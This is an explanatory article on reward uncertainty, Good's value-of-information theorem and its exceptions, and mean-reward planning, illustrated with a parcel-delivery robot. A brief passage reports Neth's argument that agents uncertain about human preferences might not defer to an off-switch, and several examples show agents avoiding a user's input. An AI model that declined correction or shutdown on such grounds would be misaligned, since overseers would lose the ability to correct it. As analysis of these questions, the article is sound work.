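# When an agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to learn what people want

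## What it means for an agent to be uncertain about human preferences

Reward uncertainty is an approach to building AI agents in which designers give the agent several candidate goals instead of one fixed goal. They assign each candidate a probability of being the goal a person really has, and the agent chooses whatever does best on average across the candidates. People who favour the approach hope that such an agent will have a reason to learn more about what people want by asking, watching, or testing an action on a small scale first. Some designs give the agent that reason and others with the same probabilities do not, depending on how the agent's planning handles future evidence.

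An article on Arbital, a website of explanatory writing on mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of a robot delivering a parcel. Based on what it has observed so far, the robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the parcel at home and 40% to the user wanting it at the office. It receives a reward of 1 for delivering to the right place and 0 for delivering to the wrong one, and nothing else affects its reward. One of its routes to the house passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch. If the user sees the parcel going the wrong way, they can say so, and the robot can infer where the parcel should go. Does the robot have any reason to choose that route, or to go out of its way to reach it?

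### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world or each action, and here it represents what a person wants. The robot has two candidates. One gives 1 to a parcel at the house and 0 to a parcel at the office, and the other reverses these numbers. The preference parameter, θ, determines which candidate is the user's, and the robot doesn't know whether its value is "home" or "office". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) writes the reward as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the actions of the human and the robot, and θ. In that paper, θ stays constant while the world changes. People do change their minds, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ vary from one round to the next, but a constant θ is adequate for a single parcel.

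A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "drive to the house" or "drive past the restaurant, go to the office if the user says so, and otherwise go to the house". Reward functions rank policies as well as outcomes. For example, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) counts one policy as preferred to another when its average reward is higher.

The robot's prior is its probabilities over θ before it takes a piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is its probabilities afterwards. Suppose the robot thinks the user wants the office with probability 0.4 and the house with probability 0.6. It then overhears the user mention the office, and such remarks point to the right place 80% of the time. The probability that the user wants the office and mentions it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that the user wants the house but mentions the office is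 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "office" rises from 40% to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%.

No such calculation can put probability on something the prior leaves out. If the user wants the parcel left with a neighbour, but the robot's prior contains only the house and the office, every remark the user makes will push the robot towards one of those wrong answers. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hadfield-Menell for a podcast on AI risk, observed that Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not really from one that excludes the truth. Hadfield-Menell said in the interview that he would fit the prior to data for a product with many users, and make the set of candidates as broad as possible for a worst-case analysis.

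A policy's expected reward is its average reward across the possibilities the agent is uncertain about, weighted by their probabilities. Driving straight to the house has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and driving straight to the office has 0.4. A robot that maximizes expected reward and can choose only between these two policies goes to the house. Nothing is wrong with that choice, so any problem would come from which policies the robot considers and how it scores them.

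In the simplest planning model, the Markov decision process, the planner sees the whole state at every step, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. A robot that knew θ would face a very easy problem of this kind. When some facts are hidden, the planner faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and has to work with probabilities over what it cannot see. The hidden fact is usually something about the world, such as whether a road is closed, but the mathematics doesn't require that. The course page *Value Uncertainty* points out that designers can easily encode uncertainty about the reward as uncertainty about the state. If the robot can be in three places (shop, house, office) and θ has two possible values, the world has six states, and the robot sees its location but never θ.

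Planning well in such a world requires belief-state planning, in which the agent treats its own future probabilities as part of the situation it is trying to influence. Being outside the restaurant with probabilities of 60/40 is a different situation, with different prospects, from being there and certain that the answer is the office. A route can be worth taking because it leads from the first situation to the second.

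### Where the idea came from

In the 1970s, economists were already studying decision makers who are unsure of their own utility functions. In computer science, Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) deals with programs that must find out what a user likes before making or recommending decisions for them. Some facts about a person's tastes matter a good deal to the decision and others hardly at all, so choosing which questions to ask is itself a problem of planning over time. Boutilier treated the user's utility function as the hidden state and weighed the effort of asking against the quality of the eventual decision.

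*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) brought the idea into AI safety. Dewey worried that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a particular reward signal, which can differ from what people value. Dewey suggested replacing the agent's single utility function with "a pool of possible utility functions" and giving each a probability that depends on the agent's history of actions and observations. (A utility function here is like a reward function, except that it scores whole histories.) The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility across the pool, weighting the utility functions in each imagined future by the probabilities it would assign them in that future. The LessWrong wiki article *Value Learning* credits Dewey's paper with suggesting value learning, which it defines as building an agent that weighs many possible sets of values by their likelihood.

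Whether an agent sees value in learning what people want can depend on which utility function it uses to score imagined futures. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum essay on Dewey's agent, illustrates this with a drone that carries a sandwich and gives equal weight to the customer's home and workplace. For a small penalty, the drone can find out where the customer is. If it scores that step by its present utility function, which rates the two places equally, the information looks worthless, even though the drone would use it properly once it had it. If it scores the step by the utility function it will have afterwards, the information is worth the penalty.

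Later work examined when such an agent has reason to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents that learn their values during development and may have a motive to interfere with that learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recast the problem as an assistance game, in which the human and the machine share the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. The subject is still open, and London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, studied what an agent gains by refining its own values.

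### Three senses of "a fixed prior"

In Dewey's proposal the probabilities move with the evidence. Yet discussions of reward uncertainty often suppose an agent with "a fixed prior" over what people want, and that phrase can mean any of the following:

- (a) The agent's probabilities never change, whatever it sees.
- (b) The agent, or its makers, learned the probabilities from past data and then froze them, and the agent now acts on them.
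- (c) The probabilities are a fixed starting point, and the agent plans to update them on all the evidence still to come.

An agent in sense (a) or (b) has no incentive to learn about preferences, while an agent in sense (c) generally has one, even though all three can start with the same 60/40 uncertainty.

Suppose a robot's probabilities never change. The user calls out from the restaurant that the parcel belongs at the office, but the robot's probabilities stay at 60/40 and it drives on to the house. It calculates an expected reward of 0.6 whether or not it talks to the user. A detour past the restaurant that uses time and battery worth 0.01 in reward would lower this to 0.59, so the robot will not make the detour. In effect, the robot treats the user's words as unrelated to θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar in their experiments, where a setting λ determines how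 nearly optimal the robot assumes the human's behaviour to be. At λ = 0, the robot updates as if the behaviour were independent of the preferences, so it learns nothing from watching.

Freezing is more common in practice and looks much more reasonable, since the 60% may summarize what the robot properly learned from months of deliveries to this user. But if the engineers then turn off learning and deploy the robot, from then on it will get the same result as in the calculation above, an expected reward of 0.6 with or without the conversation.

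Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a closely related arrangement with a learning phase, in which human and robot take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. They prove that in the deployment phase the robot does best by maximizing reward for the mean θ, as though that mean were the true value. Their robot receives no further evidence because nobody is there to provide any, whereas a frozen robot on a real street may drive past a user who is waving at it. Both robots behave the same way, and neither gains anything by asking a question.

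An agent can be frozen in this way even if the company that makes it keeps learning. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that only academics collect their training data, stop, and run the result on a test set, whereas companies keep adapting their models to new data. A manufacturer that retrains its delivery robots every month does learn about its customers, but between updates each robot plans with frozen probabilities. It has no reason to pass the restaurant for the benefit of next month's version unless its designers have included next month's deliveries in its reward and the retraining in its model of the world.

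The calculation changes if the robot can update its initial 60/40 probabilities. Suppose that the user will answer truthfully. The policy "pass the restaurant and go where the user says" earns 1 whether θ is "home" or "office", so its expected reward is 1, compared with 0.6 for driving straight to the house. The robot should therefore accept any detour that reduces its reward by less than 0.4. Its reward functions and initial probabilities are the same as before, with no bonus added for asking questions or gaining knowledge. If the robot can get only the overheard remark, which is right four times in five, following it earns 0.8 on average, 0.2 more than driving straight to the house.

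The words "in general" are needed because even this robot can lack an incentive to learn. If it starts at 90% for "home", the remark about the office raises the probability of "office" from 10% to about 31%. The house is still the better bet, so the robot would drive there whatever it overheard, and the remark has no value to it.

A robot may revise its probabilities whenever evidence arrives and still fail to plan properly for future revisions. It may ignore them when it compares routes, or judge them by its current estimate. Arbital's robot has this defect and can end up taking a wasteful detour to avoid the user.

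### How the senses get mixed up

Much of the disagreement about reward uncertainty comes from confusing these senses. Some people say that an agent which maximizes expected reward over a set of candidates is only maximizing their average, and so has no reason to ask anyone anything. Others say that an agent unsure of its reward will naturally want to find out more. The 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contains a version of each claim. Its theorem about the mean θ covers the deployment phase, while its remark that the shared reward "incentivizes the human to teach and the robot to learn", without any separate objective to that effect, covers the game as a whole. The claims are compatible because evidence is still arriving during the game but has stopped by the deployment phase. The Arbital article suggests that unspoken disagreements over this sort of detail lie behind many arguments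 about superintelligence.

Authors even use the phrase "fixed prior" in different senses. Boutilier writes of solving the elicitation problem "for a fixed prior", as opposed to working out in advance what to ask from every possible state of belief. The program with the fixed prior still updates on each answer, so this is sense (c). A reader who assumed sense (a) would think the program cannot learn.

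The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats the reward as a hidden quantity with a probability distribution that depends on the preference data, and warns that maximizing its expected value is not enough when its variance is large. It gives the example of a model that proposes a route change in a communications network without knowing whether the operator would approve, and says the model should explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation. The warning is sound for a reward model that engineers fit once and freeze. An expected reward of 0.6 can come from a certain reward of 0.6 or from a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of 0. A frozen maximizer treats the two alike, so any rule about when to ask has to come from outside the maximization.

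The warning goes too far for an agent that takes future evidence into account when it plans. Such an agent asks when asking raises its expected reward. A designer who distrusts the agent's probabilities may well want extra caution, but variance alone is a poor guide to when a question is useful. If the road to the office is closed and the parcel has to go to the house today, the robot is exactly as unsure of the user's wishes as before, but it gains nothing by stopping at the restaurant to ask.

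## Why free information is never worth less than nothing to a Bayesian

When the road is closed, the robot gains nothing by asking. This illustrates a general theorem about Bayesian agents, which hold probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Such an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts, and it expects to do better if some possible result would change what it does.

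The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in a short 1967 article, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s and that L. J. Savage had proved one in a 1954 textbook. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961, and Ronald Howard in 1966, developed the idea into a practical method for calculating what information is worth.

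Good believed that the theorem justified the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, think Good confused the advice to use all the evidence one already has with the advice to gather more. Only the advice to gather more follows from the theorem. It is also the advice that matters to a robot choosing between routes, since a robot can use every remark it happens to hear and still never go near the restaurant.

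### The theorem and its proof

Let p(θ) be the robot's current probability for each value of the preference parameter, and let R(a, θ) be the reward for act a when θ is the true value. If the robot has to choose now, the most it can expect is

V(now) = maxₐ Σ_θ p(θ) R(a, θ).

The robot works out the average reward of each act and then picks the highest. If it could learn θ first, it would pick the best act for each θ, and its expected reward before learning would be

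V(perfect) = Σ_θ p(θ) maxₐ R(a, θ).

Most evidence is imperfect. Let e stand for a possible result, such as a remark from the user, and let p(e | θ) be its probability when θ is the true value. The robot will update on e and then choose, so beforehand it expects

V(evidence) = Σₑ p(e) maxₐ Σ_θ p(θ | e) R(a, θ).

The value of perfect information is V(perfect) − V(now), and the value of imperfect information is V(evidence) − V(now).

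To prove that neither can be negative, define g(e, a) = Σ_θ p(θ) p(e | θ) R(a, θ). This is the part of act a's expected reward that comes from cases where the robot sees e. By Bayes' rule, p(e) p(θ | e) equals p(θ) p(e | θ), so V(evidence) = Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a). For any θ, the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1, so adding g(e, a) over all the results gives the ordinary expected reward of a. Hence V(now) = maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a). The two expressions differ only in whether the robot picks an act before or after adding over the results.

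Let a* be the best act before the evidence arrives. After each result e, the best act does at least as well as a*, so maxₐ g(e, a) is at least g(e, a*). Summing over all results gives V(evidence) ≥ V(now). The two sides are equal only if a* is still among the best acts after every possible result. Perfect information is the special case in which the result reveals θ.

The remark that the robot overhears, which is right 80% of the time, gives these values of g:

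| | User mentions home | User mentions office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the house | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Drive to the office | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Best act in each column | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

A robot that chooses before hearing the remark must take a whole row, and the better row is worth 0.60. Hearing the remark first lets it take the larger number in each column, which raises the total to 0.80.

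The result also follows from counting policies. A robot that will hear the remark has four: always go to the house, always go to the office, go where the remark points, or go to the other place. The first two ignore the remark and are the only policies available to a robot that hears nothing. The robot that hears the remark can still choose either of them, so its best policy can't be worse than the other robot's.

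The theorem concerns what the agent expects, so free evidence can still turn out badly. With probability 0.12, the user wants the parcel at home but mentions the office, and the robot would have done better without hearing the remark. With probability 0.32, the user mentions the office and wants the parcel there. In both cases the remark changes the robot's destination from home to the office, which loses 1 in the first case and gains 1 in the second, so the remark's expected net value is 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20.

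The theorem also doesn't require honest informants. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, describes a stranger at a racetrack who offers an opinion about which horse will win. The listener learns that the stranger gave this opinion, not that the horse will win. A listener who has properly allowed for the chance of a lie loses nothing by listening.

### What an answer is worth to the robot

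A perfect answer is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the robot. The value of an answer that is right with probability q, whichever place the user wants, depends on whether the robot would drive to the office when it hears "office". The cases where it hears "office" add 0.4q to its expected reward if it drives to the office and 0.6(1 − q) if it drives to the house. The office is the better choice only if 0.4q > 0.6(1 − q), which means q > 0.6.

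So if q is between 0.5 and 0.6, the robot goes to the house whatever the user says. It earns 0.6q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6, the same as it would have earned without asking, so the answer is worth 0. If q is above 0.6, the robot follows the answer and earns 0.6q + 0.4q = q, so the answer is worth q − 0.6. An answer that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.1, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.3.

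An informant who is reliably wrong is also useful, as long as the robot knows this. If q is below 0.4, the robot does best by going to the place the user didn't name, which makes the answer worth 0.4 − q.

The threshold of 0.6 comes from the robot's prior, because an answer changes the robot's choice only if it is more reliable than the robot's best guess. A robot that starts out 90% confident in "home" would need an answer that is right more than 90% of the time, and even a perfectly reliable answer would be worth at most 0.1 to it.

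Information is therefore worth something only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. An answer that is right 58% of the time reduces the robot's uncertainty a little, so its expected information gain, which measures learning but ignores reward, is above zero. The answer is still worth nothing here, because it would not change what the robot does. If no evidence can arrive before the choice, the agent can replace its candidate reward functions with their average, the mean reward.

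Ramsey drew the theorem as a curve. For the robot, the curve plots the highest expected reward against the probability of "office". With two destinations it is a V, falling from 1 at certainty of "home" to 0.5 at even odds, then rising back to 1 at certainty of "office". The robot starts at 40%, where the height is 0.6. The 80% remark moves it to about 73% with probability 0.44, or to about 14% with probability 0.56. Those positions still average 40%, but their heights average 0.8. A weak remark only moves the robot along the same straight arm of the V, so the average height doesn't change.

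Skyrms explains that Ramsey's own curve had no straight parts because Ramsey allowed the agent to adjust its act continuously. Such an agent gains at least a little from any evidence that shifts its probabilities. A heating controller that can choose any temperature may benefit from a faint hint about what the occupant likes, while a robot with two possible destinations may need much stronger evidence before it has reason to change its choice.

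### Comparing one source of evidence with another

Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none. In papers of 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell had already worked out when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every agent, whatever its goals. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone could imitate B by randomly scrambling A's reports, without knowing anything more about the truth. Blackwell showed that every expected-reward maximizer does at least as well with A as with B in every decision if and only if B is a garbling of A.

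For example, anyone with an answer that is right 90% of the time can produce one that is right 80% of the time by reversing it at random one time in eight. The 90% answer is therefore at least as valuable to any robot, whatever its prior and reward functions. A designer who removes noise from a robot's microphone can be sure, without knowing what users want, that the change won't make their remarks less valuable to the robot.

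Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of sources unranked, however. Suppose that a user who wants the parcel at the office waves to the robot half the time, and a user who wants it at home never waves. A wave proves that the answer is "office", but the lack of one proves little. Whether the robot should watch for a wave or listen for the 80% remark depends on where it starts:

| Robot's prior for "home" | Value of watching for a wave | Value of the 80% remark |
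|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The robot that is nearly sure of "home" needs strong evidence to change its decision, and only the wave is strong enough. The robot that leans towards the office does better with the remark, which can provide useful evidence for either destination. Neither source is a garbling of the other, so neither watching people nor asking them is better in general.

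### Evidence that costs something, or changes more than beliefs

The proof relies on several assumptions, and agents can have good reason to refuse information when one of them fails. The most common reason is that getting information takes time or other resources. Neth remarks that nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. If the time and battery used in asking reduce the robot's reward by c, it should ask only when q − 0.6 is greater than c, so a detour that reduces reward by 0.01 requires an answer that is right more than 61% of the time. The theorem can easily accommodate this loss by subtracting it from the information's value.

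The proof also assumes that looking changes nothing except the agent's beliefs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who could look up the villain's name before deciding. The reader prefers the novel for its suspense, which looking up the name would destroy.

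Bradley and Steele reply that the information in cases like this was never free, because knowing the ending makes the book less enjoyable to read. That seems right, though it means the theorem applies to fewer cases. Schwarz also objects that the usual proof leaves out part of what the agent learns. Someone who looks up the villain learns who it is, and also learns that they now know it. A robot that asks a question likewise changes the world a little, because the user now knows that the robot is unsure and may have been interrupted.

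Stranger exceptions arise when somebody has predicted the agent's choice. In one of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would take if given no evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. A third party then offers the person a note naming the box with the dollar, and the note is 90% likely to be right. Without reading the note, the person is sure to get the dollar, but after reading it they will follow it and so can expect only 90 cents. A customer could put a delivery robot in the same position by learning where it goes when nobody intervenes and waiting there.

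Evidential decision theory can lead a person to refuse free information, as a version of Newcomb's problem shows. A predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it expects the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the chooser to also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one is doing it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Now suppose that the predictor first offers a look inside the opaque box. A follower of the theory who looked would take both boxes whatever the opaque one contained, and a person who does that has probably found it empty. The follower therefore refuses to look.

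Skyrms argues that Good's theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which rates acts by what they cause. Schwarz is unconvinced, and the psychologist's boxes are a counterexample for causal decision theorists too. This dispute doesn't matter for a parcel robot whose user isn't predicting its behaviour.

### Agents that doubt their own reasoning

Good also assumed that the agent will update correctly and then choose the best act. In Skyrms's example of how updating can fail, a prisoner expects a captor to insert a brain worm that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner therefore has good reason to avoid experiments.

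Neth points out that the proof requires the agent both to update correctly and to be certain in advance that it will. In Neth's simplest example, Ann can bet on the second of two fair coin tosses, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She is offered a look at the first toss, which has no bearing on the second, so she should decline the bet whatever she sees. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% sure that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take the bet, which she now values at −$0.50. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, so she should refuse the free look.

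The evidence can be relevant and still not be worth having. In a second example the coin has an unknown bias, and one toss is a fair guide to the next. Ann would gain a third of a dollar on average from a sensible response to what she sees, and lose two dollars from an overconfident one. She should refuse to look if she thinks the chance of overconfidence is more than one in seven. (With the figures Neth gives, the sensible bet and the reckless one look equally good to someone who is exactly 90% confident, so Ann has to be slightly more overconfident than that.)

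The delivery robot is in Ann's position if it starts out 90% confident in "home". The user's remark, which is 80% reliable, should then not change its route. If the robot overreacts and follows the remark, it will be right only 80% of the time. A robot that assigns probability ε to overreacting would therefore give up as much as 0.1ε in reward to avoid hearing the user.

Neth argues that an agent with such doubts can still be fully rational, so the theorem can't be defended by saying that it only covers fully rational agents. A person can always update correctly, and intend to keep doing so, without being certain that they will, just as someone can plan to run ten kilometres while admitting that they may not finish. Neth adds that any physical agent can malfunction, including an AI system. Designers have little reason to doubt that a program applying Bayes' rule to two hypotheses will update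 correctly, but they have much more reason for doubt when a large neural network approximates the rule in a way nobody fully understands.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) applies this work to a well-known argument that AI agents will defer to people because the agents are uncertain about human preferences. Neth argues that the agents might not defer, either because they don't value learning or because they aren't certain that what they learn will be people's actual preferences.

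Good's theorem holds even without Bayes' rule if the agent trusts its later self. Skyrms's condition for this trust is that, on the supposition that the agent's probability for a claim will become r, its present probability for that claim is r. An agent that meets this condition gains from free evidence even if it can't put what it observed into words, as when a robot interprets a tone of voice. The overreacting robot fails the condition because, on the supposition that it will hear "office" and become convinced, its present probability for "office" is still only about 31%.

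### Agents that don't maximize expected reward

The remaining assumption is that the agent chooses by maximizing expected reward. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), argues that looking for more evidence can be a bad idea when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the prospect of good evidence. Her theory lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes, which expected-reward maximizers don't do.

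Suppose that the robot in the parcel problem can also return the parcel to the depot, for a reward of 0.85 whatever the user wants, and that it can first listen to a remark that is right 90% of the time. An ordinary maximizer expects 0.85 if it acts now and 0.9 if it listens and follows the remark, so it listens.

A risk-averse robot might square the probability of getting at least a given reward before using it as a weight. If it hears "home", it is 93% sure, and values a trip to the house at 0.93², or about 0.87, so it goes. If it hears "office", it is only 86% sure, values a trip to the office at about 0.73, and returns to the depot. Before listening, it therefore faces a 54% chance of 1, a 42% chance of 0.85 and a 4% chance of nothing. It values this prospect at 0.85 × 0.96² + 0.15 × 0.54², or about 0.83. That is less than the 0.85 it can have for certain, so it would rather not hear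 the remark.

Some philosophers treat results like this as an objection to Buchak's theory, and Neth reports that Buchak also considers them a serious drawback. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this sort of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

Agents with imprecise probabilities can also want to avoid information. Such an agent represents its uncertainty by a set of probabilities, and new evidence may widen the set, an effect called dilation. Bradley and Steele give an example in which ten black and ten white marbles are split in some unknown way between two urns, with ten marbles in each. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin and draws a marble from it. The probability of black is exactly 0.5, so a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected value of 1. If the agent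 learns which urn it is, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its worst expected value will then refuse the bet and get 0. Foreseeing this, it would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it is. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise find that an agent with a set of probabilities can do better by ignoring relevant information, because this avoids dilation.

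A robot could easily get into this state by not knowing how a user's words relate to their wishes. Suppose its probability for "home" is exactly 0.6, but it doesn't know how often the user's remarks are right, which could be anywhere from never to always. After any remark, its probability for "home" could be anything from 0 to 1. If it judges options by their worst case and the depot is worth 0.5, it will go to the depot after hearing the user. If it hears nothing, it will go to the house, which is worth 0.6. It would therefore give up as much as 0.1 in reward to avoid hearing the user. A robot with a single prior over how reliable the user is would either follow the remark or ignore it, and would give up no reward to avoid hearing it.

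Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld studied such cases in their 2008 paper "Is Ignorance Bliss?". In a passage that Neth quotes, they write that the only theory they know of that never lets an agent pay to avoid free data is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that meets some technical conditions. Those conditions matter only when there are infinitely many possibilities. Many writers take this as an argument for maximizing expected reward. Neth objects that maximizers who doubt their own updating also refuse free data, so the argument needs at least some qualification.

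Bradley and Steele think imprecise probabilities are reasonable and look for a better decision rule to use with them. They favour a permissive rule, which rejects an option only if some alternative clearly beats it. This rule permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it to, and earlier work shows that no other rule for imprecise probabilities does better in this respect.

The list of four policies also suggests a remedy. The risk-averse robot and the one that plans for the worst case can still choose the policy of ignoring the remark, but they foresee abandoning it once they have heard the remark. If the designers make the robot choose a complete policy before it listens and then stick to it, listening can't leave it worse off by its original standard. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes carry out a plan it would no longer choose.

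## When uncertainty reduces to an average reward function

An agent that maximizes expected reward can plan for the mean reward when it makes a single choice and cannot receive evidence about θ first. It can also do this when it acts over many steps in a world with chance events, as long as nothing it observes along the way gives it information about θ.

### Why the average is enough

Suppose that the robot follows some policy π. Let d(s) be the number of times it can expect to visit state s, with later visits counting for less if the robot discounts future rewards. When θ is the true value, its expected total reward is

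V(π, θ) = Σₛ d(s) R(s; θ).

This total is linear in the reward function. Doubling every reward doubles the total, and adding two reward functions together adds their totals. The robot doesn't know θ, so it takes the average over its probabilities:

Σ_θ p(θ) V(π, θ) = Σ_θ p(θ) Σₛ d(s) R(s; θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σ_θ p(θ) R(s; θ) = Σₛ d(s) R̄(s).

Here R̄(s) is the mean reward in state s, so the last expression is what the policy would earn if R̄ were the true reward function. Every policy therefore has the same score under the full set of probabilities as under the mean reward, so the same policy is best in both cases. The proof requires d(s) to be the same for every θ, since otherwise we could not move d(s) outside the sum over θ.

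For example, suppose the road is open with probability 0.7, and the parcel robot drives to the house if it is open and to the office otherwise. This policy earns 0.7 on average if the user wants the parcel at home and 0.3 if the user wants it at the office. Weighting these by 60% and 40% gives 0.54. The robot gets the same result if it first calculates the mean reward for each destination, 0.6 for the house and 0.4 for the office, and then computes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4.

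Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved a version of this result in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They inferred a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour and then needed to choose a policy. Searching directly for the policy with the smallest expected loss looked difficult, but the theorem allowed them to plan for the mean reward instead. They wrote the values of a policy as (I − γT)⁻¹R, where R lists the reward in each state, T holds the policy's transition probabilities and γ is the discount factor. The matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ doesn't depend on the rewards, so the policy's values are linear in R.

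Their theorem is a little too broad. It covers many ways of combining a policy's losses from different starting states, including the square root of the sum of their squares. The proof shows that the mean-reward policy has the highest expected reward from every state, which is enough if the losses are added up. If they are squared first, it matters whether large losses from different states tend to occur together, and another policy may do better.

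Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the result to the deployment phase of their game. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent proof that allows for continuous states and infinitely many reward functions, provided that the total reward is bounded. It assumes that the reward function and the robot's path through the world are statistically independent, which is the same as requiring that d(s) not vary with θ.

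The mean reward function can differ from every candidate. No user values a parcel at the house at 0.6, but the robot plans as if its user did.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a robot that makes office supplies. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. If it makes p paperclips and q staples, its reward is θp + (1 − θ)q. The value of θ ranges from 0, for a person who cares only about staples, to 1, for a person who cares only about paperclips. The robot initially treats every value in this range as equally likely.

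| θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 67.5 | 50 | 22.5 |
| 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| 3/4 | 22.5 | 50 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Average over all θ | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The averages in the bottom row match the row for θ = 1/2, the mean of θ. So the robot makes 50 of each item, as it would if it knew the person valued the two equally.

A robot that knew θ would do better. It would make staples if θ is below 4/9, since 90(1 − θ) is then more than 50, and paperclips if θ is above 5/9. Between those values, it would make 50 of each. Paperclips contribute ∫ 90θ dθ from 5/9 to 1, which is 45 × (1 − 25/81), or about 31.1, to the expected score. Staples contribute the same amount at the other end, and the middle band contributes 50 × 1/9, or about 5.6. Knowing θ would therefore raise the robot's expected score from 50 to about 67.8, a gain of about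 17.8.

The robot can do this calculation too, so it may know that it loses 17.8 on average by not knowing θ. But all three of its actions make office supplies, and none of them would tell it anything about θ. Adding a button labelled "ask" would change nothing if the robot's model of the world didn't include an answer, because pressing the button would then only waste time.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner uses "value of reward information" to mean how much an agent would gain from knowing the reward function perfectly. He leaves open the question of when this value is small. The paperclip example suggests that it is small when one policy is close to the best for every reward function the agent still considers possible. Suppose the robot has learned from an earlier action by the human that θ is below 1/3, with every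 value in that range equally likely. The mean θ is now 1/6, and the robot makes 90 staples and expects to score 75. Staples are the best choice for every θ below 4/9, so learning the exact value would not improve its expected score. If it had learned instead that θ was between 1/3 and 2/3, it would make 50 of each, and learning the exact value would raise its expected score by about 3.3.

The mean on its own doesn't show how much is at stake. These three robots all have a mean θ of 1/2:

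| Robot's beliefs about θ | What it makes | Expected score | Value of learning θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1/2 | 50 of each | 50 | 0 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 50 of each | 50 | 17.8 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 50 of each | 50 | 40 |

The robots can't be told apart by their behaviour or by their mean reward function. Schwarzer and colleagues' method produces this mean. They train a model on examples of human behaviour paired with known rewards, and prove that with enough data and a flexible enough model, its predictions approach the mean of the posterior. Planning with those predictions is then as good as planning with the whole posterior, but only because the robot will learn nothing more about the person's goals. The paper doesn't cover repeated interaction between human and robot. A designer who later wanted this robot to ask questions would also need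 the spread of the posterior, which the trained model doesn't supply.

It is also safer to use the mean reward than the mean θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the mean θ, which gives the same answer when the reward is linear in θ, as it is here. Suppose instead that a paperclip were worth θ² and a staple 1 − θ², and that θ were equally likely to be 0 or 1. A robot planning for the mean, θ = 1/2, would value staples at 0.75 each and make 90 of them, expecting a reward of 67.5. But staples would be worth 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average reward would be 45. If it maximized the mean reward instead, it would make 50 of each.

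### Uncertainty and expected information

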